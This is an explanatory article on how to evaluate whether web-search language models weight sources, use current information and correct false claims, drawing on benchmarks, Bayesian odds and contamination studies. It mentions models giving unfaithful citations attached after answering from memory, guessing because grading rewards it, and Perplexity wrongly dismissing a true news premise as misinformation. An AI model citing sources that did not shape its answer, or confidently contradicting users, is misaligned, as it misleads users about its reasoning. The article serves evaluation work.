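# Evaluating whether language models with web search weight sources and correct errors soundly

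## Search tools, memory and the three skills to be judged

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more text. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one, and most can also search the web. A model with web search sends queries to a search engine, reads the results and writes an answer with links to some of the pages. An evaluation of such a model tests whether its answers are right and whether it reached them soundly, by giving better sources more weight, using information that still holds and correcting false claims. A reader can't tell from a right answer alone how the model reached it, because the model could have written the same sentence from what it learned in training or by luck.

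### How a model answers with search

Without a search tool, a model has only its memory, which is what it can state from its training. Researchers also call this parametric knowledge, because training stores it in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Memory stops at the training cutoff, the date of the latest training data. In a closed-book test, the evaluator gives the model no search tool or documents, so it must answer from memory or guess.

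A model with a search tool first decides whether to search. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers, Claude searches for recent news, current prices and facts about people or organisations that may have changed. It answers directly when the question draws on stable knowledge, such as mathematics or established facts. If the model searches, it writes one or more queries, and the search engine returns a ranked list. Each entry usually has a title, an address and a snippet, which is a short extract from the page. Anthropic's tool also gives the date the site last changed. The model can then open a page or look for a phrase inside it. OpenAI's guide to its own tool, whose examples use GPT-6.2 Astra, lists these actions separately from searching. After reading, the model may search again. Anthropic says it usually takes one to three searches to find a single fact and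 ten or more to make a comparison.

Finally, the model writes its answer and attaches citations. Google's tool links each citation to a specific passage in the answer, and Anthropic's includes up to 150 characters from the cited page. The citations may omit sources the model consulted. OpenAI's tool can return every URL the model consulted, and this list is often longer than the list of cited URLs.

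Errors occur at every one of these steps. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the event, and it denied that the capture had happened. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked the same question two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) attributes the difference to ChatGPT deciding inconsistently when to search, since the model is unlikely to have been retrained in between. The comparison is loose, because two more days of news coverage were also available, but more systematic tests also show that models search inconsistently. In August 2026 Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, gave four models 288 questions whose answers had changed after their training cutoffs. The share of questions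 for which they searched ranged from 87.5% for GPT-5-mini to 93.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two annotators then examined a sample of the wrong answers that followed a search. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they traced 43.7% to a bad query, 40.1% to outdated or otherwise inadequate sources, and 16.2% to a failure to use good evidence from the search.

A model can also answer from the list of search results without opening any page. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, told GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model ran one search, received 18 results, opened none and replied that he was, with a link to PayPal's own site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Across the experiment, Luna opened no page in 53.6% of its searches with OpenAI's own search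 tool. All these models are older than the leading systems of December 2026, so the rates are evidence that such failures occur but do not measure how often they occur now.

A model with a search tool still uses its memory, which shapes its queries and can supply the answer outright. The model failed on *Wired*'s question because it answered from memory without searching. *The Library Theorem* (2026) describes a related case in which a model could consult a store of pages. When the pages held familiar encyclopedia material, the model tended to answer from training instead of reading them, and in one setting most runs never opened a page of data. The model had to read the pages when their content could not have appeared in its training.

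### Three skills

Source weighting is how much each source moves the model's answer, given its reliability and independence. A national statistics office should ordinarily move the answer further than an anonymous post. Ten news sites that reprint one agency report should move it little further than the report alone. The skill matters most in a knowledge conflict, when retrieved documents disagree with each other or with the model's memory. Such conflicts come in several kinds that call for different treatment, but all require the model to do something other than count the pages supporting each answer.

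Using information that still holds is a separate skill, because a reliable source can be out of date. Every factual claim has a validity period, the span of time during which it holds. A superseded document is a genuine one that was once correct but no longer applies. The old article on PayPal's website is an example. PayPal is an authoritative source on who runs the company, but the article's content had expired five months earlier. A model that weighted sources only by publisher would trust the article. Newer pages are not always better, since a recent page may repeat an old figure, and the old article would be the right source for a question about who ran PayPal in 2025.

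The remaining skill is correcting false claims. A false claim may appear in the user's question, in a page the search returns or in something the model wrote earlier. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) studies the last case. In its example, an employee asks an internal assistant to check a refund rule after the assistant has already given a wrong answer. The assistant may find the governing policy in its search results but never open it, read the policy but repeat its mistake, or keep searching until it hits its limit and return nothing usable.

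Correction also includes leaving true claims alone. When *Wired* asked Perplexity, another AI search service, about Maduro's capture, it replied that the premise lacked credible support and that any reports of it probably came from misinformation, although the premise was true. A test containing only false claims would reward a model for habitually contradicting users.

### One question and four routes to its answer

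Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, use the question "How many countries recognise same-sex marriage?" to illustrate a conflict caused by outdated information. Their search returned pages with totals of 37, 38 and 35, and they say a model should prioritise the up-to-date figure.

The same search in 2026 returns sources that are harder to reconcile. At the beginning of June, Zhang's article for the news site GZERO, *A world still divided on LGBTQ rights*, counted 38 countries, the Netherlands and 37 that followed it. On 18 June the Supreme Court of Nepal ruled for same-sex marriage and required the government to ensure marriage equality, as Sugg (2026) reported in *Nepal Supreme Court rules in favour of same-sex marriage*. That would bring Zhang's count to 39. Yet GCN's *Nepal Supreme Court delivers landmark ruling in favour of same-sex marriage* calls Nepal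 the 40th country, so its list must have already had one more country than Zhang's. Pew Research Center's *Key facts about same-sex marriage around the world* (2026), published in March, gives "nearly 40 places" based on an analysis from June 2025, and it already includes Nepal, with a date of 2024. Nepal had begun to register some marriages in November 2023 under an interim court order, so Pew's entry reflects a different rule about what counts and is not a simple mistake. Brilliant Maps' *All Countries That Have Legalized & Banned Same-Sex Marriage* (2024) gives 38 and carries an update date of 13 August 2026, but its map shows the position on 1 October 2024. A model that sorted pages by date would place this one above every report of the Nepal ruling.

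The question has a definite answer if we count a country once a law or a final court ruling has opened marriage to same-sex couples. By that rule, the right answer on 1 June 2026 was 38, and a model could have reached it in at least four ways.

The model could have weighed the pages by opening Zhang's article and Pew's, noticing that Pew includes Nepal on the basis of an interim order, setting aside the totals of 35 and 37 as older, and choosing 38.

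The model could have recalled the number. Thailand and Liechtenstein, the latest additions before Nepal, date from 2025, so if a model's training data runs to later that year, it may well have included the figure 38 many times. Models can answer more questions from memory than people may expect. In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), a DeepSeek model with no documents retrieved for it matched the expected answer exactly on 36.65% of 3,869 test questions meant for search systems. The researchers chose another model, Qwen3-32B, for their experiments because its answers would depend on the evidence, but even Qwen3-32B scored 18.58% without retrieval.

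A model may also search at length for an answer it already remembers. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, recorded whether a search agent named the right answer before that answer had appeared in anything it retrieved. On OpenSeeker, an existing set of search questions, this happened in 20% of the successful runs, although the runs used about 50 retrieval calls on average. They treat the measure as a sign of prior knowledge, not proof, because a model may also name an answer early as a guess to check.

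The model could have reached the right answer by copying the top result without comparing it with anything else, if that result contained the number 38. Answering from snippets, as Luna often did, is a broader category because it includes comparing several snippets sensibly without opening any pages. That can be enough for a simple fact.

The model could also have guessed. Published totals cluster in the high thirties, so a model with only a rough idea of the trend has a fair chance of giving the right one. Walters and colleagues tested Luna on facts that changed after its training cutoff, so it could not have memorized the current values. In a closed-book test, it still answered 24 of 103 open questions (23.3%) correctly, by inference or luck. When asked to judge whether a claim was accurate, it was right 55.7% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from chance.

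After 18 June, the four routes can lead to different answers. A model that weighs the pages finds the ruling and answers 39, perhaps noting how Nepal's status affects the count. A model that recalls the number keeps answering 38 until its developer trains it on newer text. The copying model answers 38 or 40, depending on whether Brilliant Maps or GCN ranks first. The ruling does not affect the guessing model's answer.

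How a model reaches its answer therefore matters even to people who seem to need only the answer. A user who was correctly told 38 in early June can be told 38 just as confidently in December, when it is no longer correct. A developer has to know whether to fix how the model decides to search, how it reads pages or how it handles conflicts, and an auditor has to judge how it will do on questions nobody has tested.

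### Answer, evidence and stated reasoning

An evaluator therefore has three things to judge: the model's answer, the evidence it used and the reasoning it stated. The answer can be compared with a reference answer for a stated date. Success in one does not guarantee success in the others. For example, a model that searched on 19 June, found only pages from before the ruling and weighed them carefully would still have answered 38, which was wrong by then.

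The evaluator starts with the search log, which records the queries issued, the results returned and the pages opened. The log shows what the model could have used, but neither the log nor the citations show which page influenced the answer. Citation support means that the claim appears on the cited page, while citation faithfulness also requires that the page influenced the answer. If a model recalls 38 from memory and then links to Zhang's article, the citation is supported but unfaithful. This is called post-rationalisation, which means settling on an answer first and attaching a matching source afterwards.

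To judge the reasoning, the evaluator reads the reasoning trace, the text that a model writes while working towards its answer. Some providers release only a summary of it. Google's guide includes a sample response to a question about who won the Euro 2024 football championship, with separate parts: a summary of the model's thinking that notes the need to search for the result of the final, the query "UEFA Euro 2024 winner", the answer that Spain beat England 2–1, and citations to Al Jazeera and UEFA. The answer is right and the sources are good. But the final took place in July 2024, and a model of late 2026 very probably knows the score, so it could have produced the same summary, query and links while taking the result from memory.

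## Deciding what a sound answer would be

Before scoring anything, an evaluator has to decide how a sound model would respond to each question, given the pages it found. If the pages agree, the evaluator only needs to know the correct value. If they disagree, a sound model might side with one page, combine several, describe the dispute or decline to answer, and graders who expect different responses will mark the same answer differently. To set a standard for these cases, the evaluator can sort disagreements by cause and assign a response to each, or use probability theory to calculate how far each source should move the answer.

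### Sorting disagreements by cause

Cattan and colleagues took the sorting approach in CONFLICTS, a benchmark they published in June 2025. It has five categories.

| Category | Example question | Expected response | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict: the pages agree, apart from wording or level of detail | When did the Titanic set sail? | State the answer plainly, without alternatives or doubt | 161 |
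| Complementary information: the answers differ but can all be true | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers without presenting them as a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Describe the debate and summarise each side neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information: the answer changed over time | How many exoplanets have been discovered? | Give the current answer, with older ones mentioned at most as older | 62 |
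| Misinformation: at least one page is probably false or misleading | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Disregard the inaccurate page and answer from reliable ones | 5 |

An annotator can tell complementary information from conflicting opinions by asking whether one person could accept all the answers at once. For "Who has the biggest airport?", a person can agree that King Fahd International in Saudi Arabia covers the most land and that Atlanta's airport carries the most passengers, so a sound answer gives both.

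The 458 questions come from existing datasets whose questions tend to produce disagreement. Cattan and colleagues ran them through Google Search and kept an average of 9.2 results per question. Along with each result's title, snippet and date, they extracted the most relevant passage from the page, because snippets alone can mislead. Snippets for "When did Toyota first come?" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that the dates referred to different events in the company's history. Two annotators labelled each question independently and discussed their disagreements, and a third expert reviewed the result. Because the researchers chose questions likely to produce disagreement, the mix of categories does not reflect ordinary searches. The five cases of misinformation are too few to support any conclusion about that category.

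Models often put questions in the wrong category. Given the definitions and the search results, Qwen 2.5 72B named the right category for 53.1% of questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of five models, for 65.3%. The researchers then had models answer the questions and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each answer followed the expected response. With a plain prompt, the share of answers that did ranged from 59.4% for Gemma 3 27B to 68.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode. The same models included the correct fact in 87% to 92% of answers to questions that had one, so they failed more often at handling the disagreement than at finding the fact.

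Asking a model to name the category and then answer raised the share of suitable responses by 9 points on average. Doing both in a single step raised it by 3 to 17 points, depending on the model. Giving the model the true category raised it by about 24 points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode, naming the category first helped only on questions with conflicting opinions, where suitable responses rose from 36.2% to 73.3%. On questions without a conflict, they fell slightly, from 78.4% to 74.7%. Asking a model to look for conflict can evidently also make it find conflict where there is none.

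A more recent test suggests that sorting has improved but remains unreliable. In October 2026, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, 2026) gave 406 of the questions to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It named the right category for 70.0%, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Few of the questions involved misinformation, so the researchers also rewrote one page to contain a false answer in each of 96 cases that had no conflict. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of these as misinformation.

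Their results also depend on the judge. With a plain prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave suitable responses 87.9% of the time by their count, compared with 65.7% in the original study. Adding the predicted category raised this to 91.6%. But when Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same answers, adding the predicted category did not help (89.7%, against 91.1% without it). The true category helped under both judges. An evaluator who reports such a percentage should therefore name the judge and check a sample of its verdicts by hand.

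CONFLICTS covers only disagreements among documents, not those between a document and the model's memory. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a third kind, conflicts within the model's memory, where it gives different answers to the same question in different words. A model with search can face all three kinds at once. One set of search results can also fall into several of the five categories. In the same-sex marriage example, some pages were out of date and another counted differently, so a single label would leave out one of the reasons they disagreed.

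The categories also don't determine which pages to believe, because an instruction to disregard inaccurate pages is useful only to someone who can already identify them.

### Weighing sources by odds

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, fills this gap when a question has a definite answer. Suppose the answer is either A or B. The rule is:

*odds of A over B after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio of each independent report*

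The likelihood ratio of a report is the probability that the source would publish it if A were true, divided by the probability that it would do so if B were true. A ratio of 20 to 1 means the report is 20 times as likely if A is true as if B is true. Statisticians call the logarithm of this ratio the weight of evidence, and using it turns multiplication by the ratio into addition. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) adds that a ratio from a statistical model represents the evidence properly only when the model matches how the data arise.

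Suppose two values, A and B, are equally likely at first. An official register lists A, with a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1. Three social media posts give B, each with a ratio of 2 to 1, which is the ratio for a source that picks the right one of two values two times in three. If the posts are independent, their ratios multiply to 8 to 1, so the odds are 20 to 8 in favor of A, a probability of 71%. If two of the posts copy the third, the three count as one report, and the odds for A rise to 20 to 2, or 91%. A model that counted pages would choose B by three to one in both cases.

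The answer also depends on the starting odds. If a model favoured B by 3 to 1 from memory before it searched, the three independent posts would be enough to make B more likely, by 24 to 20. A sound reasoner counts that earlier belief once, as the starting odds, and does not give a page extra weight for agreeing with it. Memory also may not be independent of the pages, since the model may have learned B from the same posts in training.

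With more than two possible answers, a source's accuracy alone no longer determines the ratio. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives the general form for a source that proposes a particular value. The source's weight depends on how often it is right and how often its mistakes are that value. Suppose again that a post is right two times in three. If its mistakes are spread evenly over ten wrong values, a post giving B favours B over any one alternative by 20 to 1. If half its mistakes are B, the ratio is only 4 to 1. Agreement is therefore much stronger evidence when sources give an unusual value than when they give a common mistake, such as an old figure that many sites still carry.

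### Source independence

Reports are independent in the sense the rule requires if an error in one does not make the same error in another more likely. One cannot tell from the text of the reports whether they are independent. Bara (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* with two reports that agree on an answer and are each correct 70% of the time. Starting from even odds, the probability that they are right is 70% if one is a copy of the other and 84.5% if they are independent. A rule that uses only the reports must give the same probability in both cases, so it will be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

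An evaluator who does not know whether the posts are copies can average over the two possibilities. Suppose copying and independence seemed equally likely before anyone read the three posts. If B is true, the probability that all three posts give B is 2/3 under copying and 8/27 under independence, an average of 13/27. If A is true, the probabilities of the same three answers are 1/3 and 1/27, an average of 5/27. The posts therefore favour B by 13 to 5, which leaves overall odds of 20 to 2.6 for A, or a probability of 88%. This is much closer to the 91% for copying than to the 71% for independence, because agreement among three mediocre sources is evidence of copying.

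Many sources fall between these extremes. Two reporters at the same press conference share a source but may make different mistakes. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how many independent reports such reports equal when each is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as 1.70 independent reports if the correlation between their correctness is 0.3, and as 1.27 if it is 0.6. At a correlation of 0.3, the posts in the running example would favour B by about 3.2 to 1, leaving A at 86%. The common advice to count each source once is exact only for pure copies and otherwise discards some evidence.

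Copying is common in news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found near-copies at other outlets for 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019. They consider this a lower bound because their sample left out most of the collection, including the counterparts of many copies. In a labelled sample of matches, the usual reasons were agency reports, shared ownership and syndication. Their software recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the copies reworded by three language models. Some models also accepted far more false claims after three identical reprints than after one report.

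An evaluator who assembles the documents for a test should therefore record which ones derive from which, because others may not be able to work this out from the text. But as Bara points out, two documents with no recorded common ancestor may still share a source that nobody recorded.

### Where people disagree about the standard

The calculation needs reliability ratings. The best basis for a rating is the source's track record, meaning how often it has been right about this kind of fact. Few sources have a track record that an evaluator can look up, so most ratings rest on the judgement of experts, the evaluator or another model. CONFLICTS has no explicit ratings, but its annotators made the same kind of judgement when they picked the correct answer from the search results.

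An evaluator can limit the dispute by checking whether other reasonable ratings would change the expected answer. A stays ahead if the register's ratio is above 2 to 1 when the posts are copies, or above 8 to 1 when they are independent. Someone who rated the register at 5 to 1 would therefore choose A if the posts were copies but B if they were independent. A test question whose answer depends on such a rating is a poor test of source weighting, because it measures whether the model shares the evaluator's opinion of the register.

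Some legal scholars reject multiplying ratios as a model of proof in court. Supporters of relative plausibility theory compare competing explanations and ask, among other things, how well the evidence fits together under each. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) replies that probability can handle this if related evidence is assessed jointly. If two witnesses independently tell the same unusual story, their accounts can be stronger evidence together than separately, because liars would be unlikely to invent the same details. Joint assessment also helps avoid counting related evidence twice. For search evaluation, the objection is a useful warning against assigning each page a number and multiplying the numbers without reading the pages together.

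People also disagree about when an answer should be balanced. A neutral summary suits a question of values, such as whether humans are fundamentally good, because no body of evidence would settle it for everyone. CONFLICTS also recommends a neutral summary when research is contradictory, and gives the example "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?" But that is a question of fact, and the studies on one side may be larger or better designed. A neutral summary would then create false balance, the impression that opposing claims have similar support. In the copied-posts example, a model that reported only that sources disagree between A and B would be accurate but would hide the fact that A is ten times as likely.

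One way to settle this is to decide in advance which topics call for balance. *ARCagent* (2026) describes a system for clinical questions whose developers listed four areas where guidelines diverge, including diagnostic criteria. When a question falls in one of these areas and the retrieved sources disagree, the system must attribute each position to its source. If the sources agree, it receives a note that there is a consensus. On other questions, it ranks passages about the controversies lower so that they are less likely to affect the answer. This gives graders a clear standard, but its quality depends on the list, which somebody has to update when the guidelines change.

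Finally, whether a model should answer depends on how answers are graded as well as on its probability of being right. Under the usual grading, a right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so guessing can only raise the expected score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), later published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), proposes giving the model a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model's chance of being right is above *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper's text misprints it as 2). A model that is 71% sure of A would lose about 0.15 points on average by answering, and one that is 91% sure would gain about 0.6.

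At that threshold, a sound model answers if the posts are copies and abstains if they are independent. At 0.5 it should answer in both cases, and at 0.95 it should abstain in both. The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do, which is greater for a drug dose than for a quiz. The evaluator has to state the threshold in the prompt, because without it the model has no basis for deciding whether to guess. A model with search can also look for more evidence before abstaining, or report both the register's answer and the posts' answer, along with its confidence.

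### Measuring how an answer handles conflict

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a way to score answers without deciding which source is right. A language model splits an answer into claims and, for each claim, labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. One score, CS-C, is the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict. The other, CS-R, is the share of relevant documents that contradict a claim, averaged over all claims. Lower is better for both.

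Partial support counts as support, so a carefully worded answer can gain support from more documents. In one example, two documents supported a chatbot's recommendation that everyone be vaccinated, and two opposed it because they described exceptions such as severe allergies. All four supported an answer that recommended vaccination in general and mentioned the exceptions.

The labelling works well, with Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly determining whether a claim faced conflicting evidence in 93.5% of 2,293 test cases. Liu and colleagues then asked GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B to write reports from contradictory documents. About half of the claims in the reports conflicted with some of the evidence, and instructions to be balanced barely changed this. The most detailed instructions lowered CS-C only from 0.513 to 0.502 for GPT-5.4 Mini, and raised it for Qwen3-32B. The researchers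 suspect that the metric is partly responsible. A sentence that attributes opposite views to two sources may be split into two claims, each of which then looks one-sided.

They also gave the detected conflicts back to models and had them answer again on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Accuracy rose for all four models tested, with the largest gain for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from 84.9% to 89.0%. One failure shows the danger of judging a claim by how many documents support it. Asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, a model first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are. It then changed its answer because several retrieved documents stated that chewing gum was itself an offence.

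Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ConflictScore treats all documents alike, whatever their reliability. In the running example, one document supports answer A and three contradict it, so A has a CS-R of 0.75. Answer B gets a better score, 0.25, although A is more probable whether or not the posts are copies. Each further copy worsens A's score. The metric is therefore better suited to disputes between comparable sources than to conflicts caused by outdated or false pages, where it penalises a model for rightly ignoring them.

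The researchers suggest adding weights for reliability, and a natural choice is the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of a document's likelihood ratio. With these weights, A scores 0.41 and B scores 0.59 when the posts are independent. If the evaluator also counts the copied posts as one, A scores 0.19 and B scores 0.81.

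## Choosing questions, controlling the evidence and scoring answers

An answer shows how a model uses evidence only if different evidence could have changed it. The evaluator therefore has to test what the model can answer without searching, choose which documents it receives, and score enough answers to distinguish a real effect from noise.

### Choosing the questions

Evaluators usually start by asking every question closed-book and dropping those the model gets right. If the model then answers one of the remaining questions correctly after a search, the answer probably came from the search. But this screening also removes every case in which the model could abandon a correct answer after reading a bad page, which is a failure of source weighting. It is better to keep the questions the model can answer from memory and report results for the two groups separately.

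One closed-book run is not enough to sort questions into those a model knows and those it doesn't. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions correctly half the time. A single run puts about 50 of them in the "unknown" group, and the model would get about 25 of those right if asked again without search. An evaluator who compared the first run with a search run would credit search with about 25 corrections even if it had contributed nothing. To avoid this, the evaluator can sort the questions using several closed-book runs, then compare the search run with a new closed-book run. The questions need to be sorted again for each new model.

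Questions about recent facts reduce the problem because events after a model's training aren't in its training data. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 400 English and 400 Chinese questions whose answers depend on facts from 2026. One AI agent searches the live web and drafts a question. A second checks the recent facts against other sources and discards older facts that are too well known. A third maps the question as a graph of linked entities, looks for shortcuts to the answer and suggests how to make the question harder. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 46.2% of the English questions correctly with search tools and 9.0% without them.

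Models trained later in 2026 may already know some of these facts. The researchers therefore plan to remove questions each year that most leading models can answer closed-book and replace them with questions generated from newer facts. They consider more frequent updates impractical because new facts are scarce and the first version took about 40,000 GPU hours. Automation also lets some errors through. Two experts checked 400 of the questions and found flaws in the evidence or wording of 12.2% of them. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) also addresses the concern that search agents may only be verifying what they already know.

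One of EvoBrowseComp's filters would remove useful questions from a test of source weighting. EvoBrowseComp collected 18 trial answers to each question, three from each of six models, and discarded the question if more than 80% of them were the same wrong answer. The assumption was that such a question had a second valid answer. But models can also agree on a wrong answer because many sites repeat an old figure, and a test of source weighting needs those questions. A person should review the flagged questions before any are discarded.

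The test also needs true claims, so that a model can't score well by contradicting everything. The evaluator should report accuracy on true and false claims separately. The two sets should be about equally surprising, because otherwise a model can do well by rejecting whatever sounds unlikely without checking the evidence. The report of Maduro's capture is a good test item because it sounded false but was true.

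Researchers can easily write a false claim into a user's question, but false claims are hard to find in search results. Misinformation turned up for only 5 of the 458 CONFLICTS questions, and Cattan and colleagues suggest this is because search engines demote or block misleading pages. Most earlier studies altered genuine text to imitate misinformation.

Planting false pages this way makes a test less realistic. An article with one changed value keeps its publisher's name and style, so the model has better reason to trust it than most real misinformation. Other details in the article may contradict the new value and reveal the change. On the real web, other sites might repeat or rebut a false claim, but nobody has written about one that the evaluator has just made up.

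Planting also makes false pages far more common than usual. Suppose a model repeats a planted claim in 30% of trials. If false pages appeared for 1.1% of questions, as they did in CONFLICTS, they would cause errors in about 0.3% of answers. A planted test can therefore measure how a model reacts to a false page, but not how often its users will be misled. The test also needs a control run with the unaltered page.

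### Live, frozen and invented evidence

Testing on the live web is closest to ordinary use because it covers every step of a search. However, search results change from day to day, so if two models are tested a week apart, a difference in their scores may come from changes in the results. The evaluator also can't decide in advance what a sound answer would be, because they don't know which pages the model will find.

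A frozen document collection solves both problems. Every model searches the same documents, and the evaluator can record which are reliable, which are out of date and which copy each other. Keeping the documents fixed also lets the evaluator trace a difference in results to its cause. *Think Big, Search Small* kept the collection and search engine constant while changing the models in a system that divides the work among several agents. Using a larger model to break up the question raised accuracy by about 11 points, while using a larger model to search and read raised it by only 2.6.

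The main weakness of a frozen collection is that it ages. Its contents may enter the training data of later models, and the evaluator has to tell the model which date to assume. A small collection may also leave out the irrelevant and repetitive pages that make real searches difficult.

Using invented facts, such as the settings of a fictional software project, almost completely prevents a model from answering from memory. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) tested a model on such facts, and it attempted no answers without access to the stored facts. This makes it easy to tell which document an answer came from. But invented facts can't show whether a model gives up correct knowledge too easily, because it has no prior belief for a page to contradict.

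For most tests, a frozen collection of web pages, with a few altered, is the best starting point. A smaller live test can then show whether the model does as well when it has to find the pages itself. An evaluator who saves every search result and page from the live test can use them later to test other models.

The evaluator also has to limit how much a model can search, and this limit can change the results considerably. On EvoBrowseComp's English questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 34.5% at high reasoning effort and 16.5% at maximum effort, where it exceeded the limit of 40 tool calls on 75.5% of the questions. The lower score therefore reflects the limit as well as the model's ability.

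### When the model finds the test online

A model searching the live web may find the benchmark itself. This is called search-time contamination, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, divide it into three levels:

- **Benchmark metadata leakage:** the search results include an address that points to the benchmark, such as its page on a data-hosting site.
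- **Question-context leakage:** the model retrieves the wording of the question or the passage behind it, but not the answer.
- **Explicit answer leakage:** the model retrieves the question and its answer together.

The researchers found the first kind of leak by matching web addresses against known patterns and the second by measuring how much text a page shared with the question. For the third, they asked DeepSeek V4 Pro whether the retrieved text gave the answer. When checked against human labels on one benchmark, this step caught 83.3% of the leaks with no false alarms.

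They then ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent, on six sets of medical questions. It retrieved the correct answer outright for almost a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set that many exam-preparation sites have copied, but for fewer than 1% of those in the newer MedXpertQA. On MedMCQA, the agent's provisional answer was right 19% of the time before it retrieved the correct answer and 79% of the time one turn later.

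The effect on overall scores is less certain. The paper puts the inflation at up to 4%, a figure that seems to come from 149 biomedical questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. The agent answered 24.8% of all 149 correctly, but 20.8% of the 77 for which the detectors found no leak. Those 77 questions may have been harder. On two of the other sets, the agent did better on questions without a suspicious address than on the whole set. The detectors also found an explicit answer leak for only three of the 149 questions. If the agent had got all three wrong without the leak, its score would have been 22.8%, so the explicit leaks they found can explain at most 2 of the 4 points. A rerun with the leaking pages blocked would measure the inflation directly.

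Frequent leaks do not always raise a score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. Search raised its score only from 97% to 99%, because it could already answer nearly all the questions. Limiting a model to reputable sources doesn't necessarily prevent leaks. An agent from the company Valyu, which appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on MedQA but had them on 78% of questions from PubMedQA, which is built from PubMed articles.

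The safest precaution is to keep the questions private or give the model a closed document collection. In a live test, the evaluator can block known copies of the benchmark and search the log for the wording of each question.

### Removing labels from old documents

Documents in a closed collection can also give away the answer. If the old version of a fact carries a label such as "outdated", the model can choose correctly by reading the label, without working out which version still holds. Yadav therefore proposes a marker-free rule: the old and new versions must be identical except for the value. In one pair, a session timeout is 1800 seconds in the first version and 3600 in the second, and neither text includes a word such as "current", "legacy" or "deprecated".

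When Yadav removed an "outdated" label from an earlier test, accuracy fell by 14 points for a system that used a language model to rerank its search results and by 18 for a second baseline. Yadav's own product, which retires old facts before the model sees them, lost only 4 points. Yadav therefore has a commercial interest in the comparison. The experiments used a small model with 7 billion parameters. Larger models can also use such a label, though the size of the effect may differ.

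An evaluation of a search model should also give every document a date in the same format. If two pages differ only in the value they give, no model can tell which is newer. In Yadav's test, the only clue was the order in which the facts arrived, which ordinary retrieval did not use.

The values themselves can also hint at which one is newer. When Yadav required an answer, ordinary retrieval gave the old value for 35% to 40% of questions in three tests, but for only 15% in a test about software versions. Yadav attributes the difference to the model guessing that the higher version number is newer. To keep this guess from helping, the new value should be lower than the old one in about half the pairs. Real pages sometimes carry notices that they are out of date, and a good model should heed them, but the evaluator should test this separately.

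### Repeating runs and keeping records

The same model can answer the same question differently each time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides the resulting uncertainty into two parts. If *n* questions each receive *K* answers, then:

*variance of the average score = (variance between questions + average variance between answers to the same question ÷ K) ÷ n*

Collecting more answers per question reduces only the variance among answers to the same question. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half. An unlimited number would cut it by only two-thirds, so after a few answers per question it is usually better to add questions.

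Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, audited 628 papers and found that fewer than a quarter stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once. In one experiment, 99.8% of the repeat requests initially returned a stored copy of the first response, which made the models look perfectly consistent. Anand discovered this from the response identifiers in the log.

The log should also contain the date, the exact model version and the reasoning setting. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that providers update models without changing their names. Kaplan recommends a null test, in which the evaluator compares two sets of answers from an unchanged model. In Kaplan's study of safety behaviour, two such sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points on 180 prompts. An evaluator who skips this test may mistake a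 difference of that size for an effect of search.

### Checking the model judge

Software can compare a number or name with the reference answer, but longer answers usually need a model judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by its sensitivity, the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects. The evaluator can estimate both from a sample that humans have also graded, then correct the judge's score:

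*true accuracy = (share accepted + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

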